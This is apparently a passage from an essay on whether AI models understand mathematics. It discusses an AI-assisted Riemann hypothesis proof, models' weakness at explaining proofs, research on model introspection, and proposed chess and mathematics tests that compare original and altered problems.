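The evidence on these other abilities is patchier than the evidence that AI can prove theorems. The Riemann hypothesis proof is the best sign that a model can transfer a method, if Alpöge is right to credit Claude with adapting Stepanov's technique. But it is only one case, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans at perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

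Models have done worse at explaining. OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof does not match its Lean code, and Alpöge said he could not produce anything readable. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao treated finding, checking, explaining and publishing proofs, and working them into the shared body of mathematics, as separate stages. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) reports that Tao judged AI already strong at finding proofs and improving quickly at checking them, but thought the other stages still needed people.

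OpenAI's models evidently missed the sign error behind the company's three retracted papers. Those papers are a small share of the October release, but the release may contain other errors that nobody has noticed.

McCarthy's robot also needed to know how it had reached its beliefs. Researchers have run experiments on this kind of self-knowledge, and Gangloff reviews three. In one, from 2024, Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations. They did so better than other models could predict them, but only on simple tasks like those in their training. In another, from 2025, Anthropic inserted the numerical pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It sometimes named the concept, but not reliably.

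Hahami and colleagues then showed that much of the apparent success on the yes-or-no question came from the model's general tendency to answer yes. The model could still identify which of several sentences they had tampered with and which of two disturbances was stronger, but only when they disturbed the early layers of the network. Otherwise it did no better than chance.

People are also unreliable at reporting their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people confidently gave the wrong causes for their own behaviour. Penrose's simple argument assumes that mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing, but they may be right that a proof is valid and still be wrong about how they came to see it.

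Gangloff himself doubts that current models can invent new kinds of mathematical object. Évariste Galois explained why some fifth-degree equations can be solved by formulas and others can't by attaching to each equation a group of rearrangements of its solutions. Listing solvable equations would not have led him to that idea. Gangloff thinks that today's systems recombine existing ideas, and that most of their discoveries were particular examples and constructions. He admits that this is a conjecture, and he was writing in August 2026, before the largest results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond a particular example. It is hard to judge whether its long chain of theta lifts is a new idea or a clever recombination until more mathematicians have worked through it.

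### What each account predicts

If understanding is a set of abilities, models should acquire some of them before others, as with engines that play chess well and language models that talk about it well. Better training should then close the gaps one at a time. De Toffoli and Duede's account is about proofs and their readers, so it makes no prediction about what happens inside a model. It implies that a readable version of the Riemann proof would fix the fault, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

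Penrose's account makes a testable prediction only if a lack of awareness eventually affects what a machine does. If so, models should keep failing wherever success depends on seeing why a rule holds. One test would be to replace one of Black's dark-squared bishops in Penrose's chess position with a light-squared one. The number of pieces stays the same, but the new bishop can attack White's pawns, so the reason for the draw no longer applies. A model that had memorised "this position is a draw" would probably repeat it, while one that had understood the reason should change its verdict and explain why. Researchers could compose hundreds of such pairs of original and altered problems, in chess and in mathematics, and give them to people as well.

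If models passed these tests as reliably as strong players and good mathematicians do, supporters of the ability account would say that the models understood. Penrose could reply that they were only clever, but he could no longer cite their behaviour as evidence and would need a theory of which physical systems are conscious. If models kept failing these tests while improving at everything else, his view would gain some support. Gangloff's conjecture would gain as much, because it predicts the same failures from the way current models work, without assuming that every algorithm must share them.
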